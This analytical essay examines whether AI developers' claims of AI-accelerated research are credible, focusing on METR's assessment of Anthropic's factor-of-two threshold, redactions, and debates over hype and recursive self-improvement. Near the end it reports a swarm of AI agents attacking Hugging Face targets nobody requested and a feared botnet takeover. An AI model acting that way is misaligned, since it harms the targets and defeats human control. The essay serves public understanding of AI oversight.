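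The objection is therefore most convincing as an argument for a better test next time. The second goal needs one soon, because its description has already shifted. In October 2025, The Decoder described a "fully autonomous" researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI described one that "can work under human supervision". A system that ran whole projects by itself and had people review the results could fit both descriptions, but a somewhat better intern would also fit the second. Before March 2028, OpenAI could publish the kinds of project the researcher must complete, the success rate it must reach and the amount of human help it may receive, and ask an independent evaluator to grade the system.

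## Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold and the outside review

OpenAI set its own goal for an automated research intern and graded the result itself. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but in 2026 it let METR examine much of the evidence. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk documents between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its *Updates*. The last came out on November 5, with a longer assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving and why.

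METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July. In August, the company had told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research that much. The two disagree partly about whether a number just below 2 should count as 2, and partly about what the number measures.

### What the factor of 2 compares

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace at which its models get better. Until April 2026 its wording was "doubling the rate of progress", which was easy to mistake for a doubling of researchers' productivity. In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases it as two conditions:

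1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period while AI still contributed little to AI research.
2. This is plausibly the result of AI automating the research, and not of faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Doubling the pace of AI progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Under the Redwood Research formula used earlier for Anthropic's fourfold estimate, doubling their productivity would make AI progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Someone who misread the old wording would therefore have thought the threshold was far lower than Anthropic intended.

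Cotra works out how productive researchers would have to become for progress to double. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the gains from better methods, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, all of the extra speed has to come from better methods. Suppose that methods used to supply two-thirds of the growth and computing power one-third. For total growth to double, methods must now supply five-thirds of the old total, or 2.5 times as much as before. If the old shares were equal, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra also gets roughly 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

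Cotra then assumes for simplicity that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so the pace of discovery grows only with the square root of labour. To make discoveries two to three times as fast, AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by four to nine. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and warns that the true number could be substantially higher or lower. Redwood's formula, which ignores the depletion of easy ideas, gives about five.

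### The February risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic relied on its own tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how its staff used the model. It published a summary of the survey's results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* observes that the argument depended substantially on evidence the public could not see.

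In a review published on May 8, METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was "inadequate to establish this". Most of its criticism concerned the survey, which had too few respondents and overly coarse answer options. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one when summarising the results.

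If a company asks twenty randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher, and all twenty say no, as many as 14 percent of the whole staff could still believe that it could. Asking more people would reduce this uncertainty but would not fix poor calibration, because a thousand people can share the same mistaken impression of how much a model helps them.

METR's other main objection, and the more important one, was that Anthropic had looked for full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before that. A model that cannot run a laboratory alone may still double the pace of the people working there, and Anthropic's later threshold covers that case.

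METR wrote that it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion if it had to rely on the February report alone. It agreed because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6, namely its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. That is reasonable evidence about a model that many outsiders had used for three months. But Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's best model when METR's review appeared, because the company had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview a month earlier.

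METR recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. METR wrote an updated version of the review in advance because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### The August report, in public and in private

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14. The 186-page report covered February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company rated the risk from automated research as low. The blogger saw "noticeably less conviction" behind that rating than before, because Anthropic's models had saturated the company's best task-based tests.

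In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

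METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative for Anthropic to describe this as roughly two than as less than two. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

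Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so calling it false would go too far. But it would have been just as accurate at a factor of 1.2 as at 1.97, so readers could not tell that the company was within two percent of its threshold on one measure, or that it thought it might have crossed it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said publicly that it could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections. It could have made a similar statement in August 2026, since it privately considered a crossing plausible.

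In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. METR also found it plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before a model becomes dangerous. A company can be improving its models twice as fast as before even if its current models still can't cause a catastrophe.

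This finding also came late, as METR published it 113 days after July 15. If Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, as METR estimated, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in about seven months. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, could have asked for an external review of the report. It had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, which urged it to request one next time. Mowshowitz also complained that Anthropic conceded several objections to its argument without changing its conclusions.

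### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's broader study ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, including scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

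The main public measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so researchers can compare models over a long period even after individual tests become too easy. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be a factor of 1.9.

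| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The 95 percent interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models were also close to saturating a growing number of the benchmarks, which makes recent scores harder to compare.

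METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do, which would make the lower figure a less reliable measure of its real progress.

Including unreleased models made the acceleration look more lasting. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so models the company never released appear on the same timeline as the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The internal models make that interpretation hard to defend. They also raised the estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7, in an Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.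 Another Anthropic system card, six weeks earlier, had put it at 1.5 or more, so METR's result was not far from what the company had already disclosed in its more technical documents.

These measurements all concern well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR warned that progress on "messy" tasks might not have accelerated as much. Mowshowitz thinks METR presented the index because it was the part of the case Anthropic allowed it to show, and that the unpublished evidence is stronger. He may be right, since METR says its judgement rests on more than the benchmarks. But readers can't check the unpublished evidence, and the published part alone supports anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling.

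### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, and called this estimate substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had simply increased its training compute faster than before. It also thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

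Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model let them do their own work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and such self-reports are known to be unreliable. Cotra points out that the estimate is consistent with the roughly tenfold gain in labour that her model requires.

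If AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate, less than the headline figure of 1.9. The total increase was 0.9 times the earlier rate, and 80 percent of that is 0.72.

| Total pace | AI's effect alone, at 80 percent of the gain |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 2.8 times | 2.4 times |

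The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI's effect alone to reach 2. That is inside METR's 95 percent interval but well above its central estimate.

Even the figure of 1.7 combines numbers from different periods. The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, while the 80 percent is for October 2026. If AI caused only 60 percent of the gain over the whole year, its average effect would be about 1.5. But the pace in October 2026 may have been above the year's average, which would make AI's effect at that point larger.

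METR reported that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers had described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls the central finding significant despite all the qualifications, and says it raises the question of what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. METR measured something closer to AI-assisted research than to AI improving itself without people, which also counts toward Anthropic's threshold if it is fast enough.

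### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. On Cotra's reading, the first condition counts the whole acceleration, whatever caused it, and the second requires only that AI is a plausible cause. METR's judgement that the acceleration was a factor of about 2, with AI responsible for most of it, would then be enough to meet both conditions.

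If the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI caused, the relevant figure is about 1.7 and Anthropic was still below the threshold. The July wording, as Cotra paraphrases it, favours counting the total acceleration. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August statement compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, which isolates AI's effect. "A factor of 2" can therefore refer to different quantities in documents Anthropic published within weeks of each other.

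| Where the factor appears | What gets faster | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold, July (Cotra's paraphrase) | Overall capabilities, plausibly because of AI | The fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |
| Anthropic's public report, August (Benzinga's summary) | Anthropic's AI research | The same research without AI |
| METR's assessment, November | Capabilities on well-specified tasks | The rate from March 2024 to October 2025 |

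METR's baseline is a problem for Cotra's conclusion, because the threshold uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI mattered, while METR used the rate over a particular period. METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have been improving unusually slowly before late 2025. For example, if Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year over METR's baseline period but the fastest sustained rate had been 12, a later pace of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times METR's baseline but only about 1.6 times the fastest sustained rate.

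The baseline could also make the increase look too small. It runs until October 2025, when Anthropic's engineers had already been using Claude Code for months. If AI had sped up their work by then, METR was comparing two accelerated periods, and the increase over the period before the speedup would be larger than 1.9.

The difference in subject matter also weakens Cotra's argument. Anthropic's condition concerns overall capabilities, and METR was much less sure about tasks that are hard to specify. In Cotra's favour, Anthropic only has to expect progress to be twice as fast to meet the condition. Cotra reports that in early November the company told investors in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is stronger than its public statement in August. The difference could reflect three months of progress, the legal risk of leaving something out of a filing, or both.

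The public evidence supports METR's word "plausible" better than Cotra's conclusion that the threshold has already been crossed, but it does not settle the matter in Anthropic's favour either. The main estimate is so close to 2, and so uncertain, that the answer depends on the baseline and the definition, both of which Anthropic chooses.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In the first paragraph of the assessment, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic did not redact METR's highest-level conclusions about risk.

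A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the hidden material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Someone who read the full version might therefore still not reach a firm answer.

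Anthropic said it was removing confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

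This explanation is credible for some of the material. A rival that learned which bottleneck Anthropic had overcome would know where to focus, and a company that wants the industry to slow down has a reason to prevent that. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would remove the same pages, so little can be inferred from the redactions about Anthropic's motives. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

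The redactions make it hardest to check how much of the speedup AI caused, which is what the threshold is about. Outsiders can at least dispute the estimate of 1.9, because METR published how it changes under different assumptions. They can't do the same with the 80 percent because, according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause of the current pace. Readers must therefore take the 80 percent most on trust, even though it determines whether the AI-caused factor is 1.7 or, say, 1.4.

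### METR's terms and incentives

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment, according to Chan and Huamani, but METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and accepts no compensation for such work. Calling the assessment "commissioned" would therefore be misleading if it implied that Anthropic paid for it. METR discloses that AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens for using them. For this assessment, Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. METR also raised funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months before mid-August.

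METR depends on Anthropic more for access than for money, and it has reasons to stay on good terms with the company it is judging. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to AI companies. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. During the assessment, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and named METR as a suitable one.

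The results don't look like a favour to Anthropic, though. METR said publicly that the August report understated the acceleration, and that METR and Anthropic disagreed about how to describe being close to the threshold. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. However, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast, even if the finding embarrassed its safety team.

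Anthropic's control over the scope of METR's work is a greater weakness than the free tokens. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and improving safety, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. The check would have been useful because Amodei had just asked the whole industry to improve capabilities more slowly, and a company's use of computing power is among the few things that could show whether it is following its own advice.

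### Calls for a subpoena and for better disclosure

The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that legislators should want to see METR's full report and learn whatever else Amodei and the company know. He also praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation. He preferred a heavily redacted report to none and did not regard the redactions as a scandal.

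Congress could use a subpoena to obtain material that METR had agreed not to reveal, including the private August report. Members of Congress do not depend on Anthropic for access, but most know much less about AI research than METR does. If a committee kept the documents confidential, the public would still have to rely on the judgement of a few people who had seen the evidence. The subpoena would help most if it led to a fuller public version.

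*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had made a broader case for openness in September, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". People were discussing how to verify and audit companies' safety claims, but companies did not make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could test. The August report illustrates the problem, since METR needed private figures to calculate the 1.97 that showed "not yet by a factor of 2" was uninformative.

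METR has also published a proposal to tell the public more about loss of control, the danger that people will no longer be able to direct or stop AI systems. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR has already suggested smaller changes that a company could make at once, such as surveying more staff with better questions, reporting indicators that give earlier warning, and describing a result of 1.97 as roughly two. For its threshold on automated research, Anthropic could state its best estimate with a range, its baseline period, the share it attributes to AI, and the date of the newest model it counted. METR published all four kinds of information in November, after Anthropic had removed everything it thought would help a competitor.

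## Hype or substance: the general arguments

METR and Anthropic could argue about whether 1.97 counts as 2 because both had seen the figure. Most people judging a developer's announcement have no such evidence, so they rely on general arguments. Some suspect that the company is advertising or trying to shape the law. Others doubt that faster coding leads to self-improving AI, and still others think companies reveal too little of what they know.

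### Warnings as advertising

The commercial argument is that a developer profits when people think its models are powerful, and that calling a model dangerous makes it sound powerful. When Dario Amodei published a 38-page essay on the risks of AI in January 2026, Quartz described his warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

Events at Anthropic in 2026 fit this suspicion. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed confidentially to sell shares. Three days later it published "When AI builds itself", and Fortune (2026) drew attention to the timing. On September 12, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. The prospectus became public on October 26, and trading began on November 19. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares were priced at $83 and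 opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. But Anthropic had been issuing warnings for years, so some were bound to fall close to the sale whatever the motive.

The prospectus is a better test of whether Anthropic uses warnings of danger to attract money, because the company wrote it for potential investors. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly there and tried to sound like a normal company. It was much bolder about self-improvement. On Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves this. Commercial motives therefore explain claims about ability and progress better than they explain warnings of catastrophe.

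Some statements can both warn of a risk and promote the product. Nolan quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells investors that its models are taking over more and more of its programming and research. Anthropic presents this as a risk, since a misaligned model could undermine that work or the training of later models. An investor can also read it as news that the product already does some of the industry's most expensive work.

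Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. California is using OpenAI's past warnings against it in court, and David Sacks used Anthropic's to justify the order that took Fable 5 offline in June. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which would be an unusual marketing claim.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has probably been more expensive. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but that an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The dispute suggests that Anthropic will give up business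 for a principle, but it is not evidence that the company describes its models accurately.

Anthropic's ownership structure makes its founders' motives harder to judge. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, so outside investors cannot force the founders to put profit before caution. But the founders also own shares and gain when the price rises.

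Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest a different commercial motive, which is that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending their investors' money so quickly. Anthropic, at least, was not short of cash. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the filing, the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. A company with bills that large would benefit if its rivals slowed down, so the theory is more plausible if the motive is future costs rather than a current shortage of cash.

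### Rules that favour the leaders

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Critics who see it here note that safety rules often carry fixed costs. If an auditing law cost each developer $50 million a year, Anthropic, with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, would take in that sum in under seven hours. A start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would have to close or sell itself.

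Both the right and the left make this accusation. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. When Amodei called for a slowdown a year later, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Sacks wants product liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes, and opposes requiring officials to approve models in advance.

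Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026) makes the fullest case, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes Amodei means what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because the government would require every developer to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf would prefer tougher enforcement of existing law, and cites Lina Khan, a former Federal Trade Commission head, who thinks the agency could do much more.

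The companies' record on actual bills is mixed. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and outside audits for very expensive models. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter California bill that became law.

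OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 counts against the simple version of the capture theory, in which companies want heavy rules to crush small rivals. The design of SB 53 also counts against it, because the law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and so does little to shut out start-ups. In a more plausible version, companies ask for regulation in general, resist bills that would bind them tightly, and support a mild law that makes a strict one less likely. OpenAI's conduct in 2023 and 2024 fits this version, but Anthropic's fits it only partly, since Anthropic gave qualified support to SB 1047, the stricter bill.

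Capture is a more serious worry with a joint slowdown. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of AI, and acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei also writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everybody slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead, and Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning. But any fair slowdown would have this effect, even one that the danger fully justified, so the objection has no bearing on whether a slowdown is needed, though it is a reason for somebody other than the leading companies to set the terms.

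### Why faster coding need not compound

Some sceptics accept that the companies are sincere and that AI helps to build AI, but doubt that this will lead to runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

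In the formula used earlier for I. J. Good's argument, each gain is *r* times the gain before it, and the loop sustains itself once *r* reaches 1. If the estimate is right and today's loop is five to ten times too weak, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2. An improvement of one unit by human researchers would then lead to between 0.11 and 0.25 further units from AI in total before the effect died out.

Naam thinks the self-improvement loop is weak partly because ideas get harder to find. If every doubling of a model's efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last one, a new model that makes researchers 1.5 times as productive would only keep progress at its old speed. Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

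The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because friction wastes part of each gain before it reaches the next round. For example, a new model might be able to make the next round of research 20 percent faster. If waiting for computing power and checking the model's mistakes use up half of that gain, the next round is only 10 percent faster, and the same losses recur in every later round.

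Developers train models to code by giving them problems with answers that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and making text similar to the successful answers more likely. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, works well for code and mathematics. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that progress on such tasks does not imply progress on the others that self-improvement requires, because no program can check whether a research question was worth asking. He compares a closed loop of AI agents to a microphone too close to its own speaker, which turns any sound into noise. The comparison fits a sealed system better than a real laboratory, where experiments, users and human researchers keep supplying new information.

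Salvaggio's best evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, but not the paper or its findings. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access. The teams then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

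The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They spent less than half of their model budget, although neither paper had met its own agent's standard.

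The agents' response to criticism is especially relevant to the idea of a closed loop, because they received useful feedback but could not make good use of it. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to seek reviews from other AI systems, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents added caveats to their papers instead of redesigning the research. In early trials of *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark on open research questions, agents often ended their sessions without a complete submission.

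Two papers make a very small sample. Agents that could succeed half the time would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the software around the first model caused them. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the result is better evidence about what agents could do in the summer of 2026 than at the end of the year.

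The design still has a clear advantage over the usual way of proving that AI can do research, which is to get an AI-written paper past anonymous reviewers. A developer can easily produce many papers, announce the acceptances and leave out the rest. If each paper has a 5 percent chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

METR's researchers answer some of the technical doubts with economic models in which bottlenecks make acceleration harder but do not rule it out. In Thomas Kwa's model, researchers can switch to the kinds of work that AI has made easier. In Ajeya Cotra's, progress can still double when computing power is short and the easy ideas are used up, if AI adds enough labour.

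Measurements now support part of this reply. METR's November estimate for Anthropic implies that AI alone raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. In the formula above, that corresponds to an *r* of about 0.4, which is at least twice what Naam's estimate suggests and less than half of what a self-sustaining loop requires. The comparison is crude, and outsiders cannot check how METR worked out AI's share. But it suggests the important question is whether *r* is rising. A loop that is too weak in 2026 could become strong enough later if AI takes over the parts of research that people still do.

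Anthropic's argument in June that nothing it could measure had yet slowed down is weaker evidence, because bottlenecks show up late. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half of a project's time, making coding two, four and eight times as fast makes the whole project 1.33, 1.6 and 1.78 times as fast. The project keeps getting faster even as it nears its limit of twice the original speed, and a company that tracked only its coding speed would see no slowdown. METR's estimate is more persuasive because it tracks the ability of the finished models.

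### Too little, too late

Other critics think the companies say too little. A developer is the first to learn what its models can do, and it has reasons to keep quiet: rivals may copy its methods, regulators may intervene, and investors may become alarmed. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). By then, more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation. If the companies' warnings were only advertising, it would be surprising for their own staff to find them too weak.

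The documents give this argument some support. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how fast its research was accelerating. The prospectus's brief warning about existential risk is also mild compared with Amodei's own estimate, recalled by Nolan, that AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of destroying humanity.

In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues searched the 81-page system card, OpenAI's safety document, and found no mention of this. The self-improvement thresholds concern precisely this kind of help, in which one model helps to train another. Either the help was too minor to matter for safety, in which case OpenAI oversold it in the advertisement, or OpenAI left out of the card something that readers needed.

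The companies can reply that some silence is responsible. Anthropic could not responsibly publish the software flaws that Mythos Preview had found until they were fixed, and details of how to speed up AI research would help rivals do the same. This argument supports withholding methods, but it is a weak reason to withhold results, because a company can state that its best estimate is just below a threshold without revealing how it reached that estimate.

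A company can engage in both hype and understatement. Anthropic could exaggerate its models' abilities to customers and minimise their dangers to investors. It could also describe the same trade-off differently to different audiences. Mowshowitz found that the October prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei told the public that the company had given up revenue many times for its mission.

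### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs the sender nothing and nobody can check it. A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for the sender if the message were false. Suppose a warning costs nothing to issue and brings a company publicity worth $5 million. The company gains by issuing it whether or not the danger is real. Now suppose outside testers will examine the model, and a company caught exaggerating loses $8 million in business. Then only a company with a real danger to report gains from the warning, so readers have more reason to believe it.

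Bayes' rule shows how much more. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and the company issues a warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is real.

| How often the company warns when there is no danger | Reader's belief before the warning | Reader's belief after it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 27% |
| 10% | 20% | 69% |

An example with 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, shows where the first result comes from. If the company warns about 18 of the dangerous models and 48 of the 80 safe ones, 18 of its 66 warnings are right, or 27 percent. If it warns about only 10 percent of the safe models, it issues 8 false warnings, and 18 of its 26 warnings are right, or 69 percent. The wording of the warnings can be identical in both cases, but the company issues false ones more often in the first. A profit motive encourages false warnings, and outside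 checks discourage them.

The absence of a warning is also evidence. If the company warns 90 percent of the time when there is danger and 10 percent when there isn't, a release without a warning should lower the reader's estimate of the chance of danger from 20 percent to about 3 percent. If it reports only half of the real dangers, with the same rate of false warnings, the estimate should fall only to about 12 percent. Critics of hype and critics of secrecy are therefore both objecting that the company's warnings are an unreliable guide to danger.

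### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei's September essay is a good test case for this because it combines a warning that required little sacrifice from him with promises that could require more from Anthropic. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents pursued targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

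Amodei also changed how he used the term "recursive self-improvement". In June, Anthropic had reserved it for AI that designs and builds its successor without people, and had written that the company had not reached that point. In September, Amodei used it for AI that speeds up its developers' work, and wrote that this "is starting to happen". Readers who remembered the June definition could have concluded that Anthropic had reached the final stage within three months. In November, Amodei restored part of the distinction by proposing speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement.

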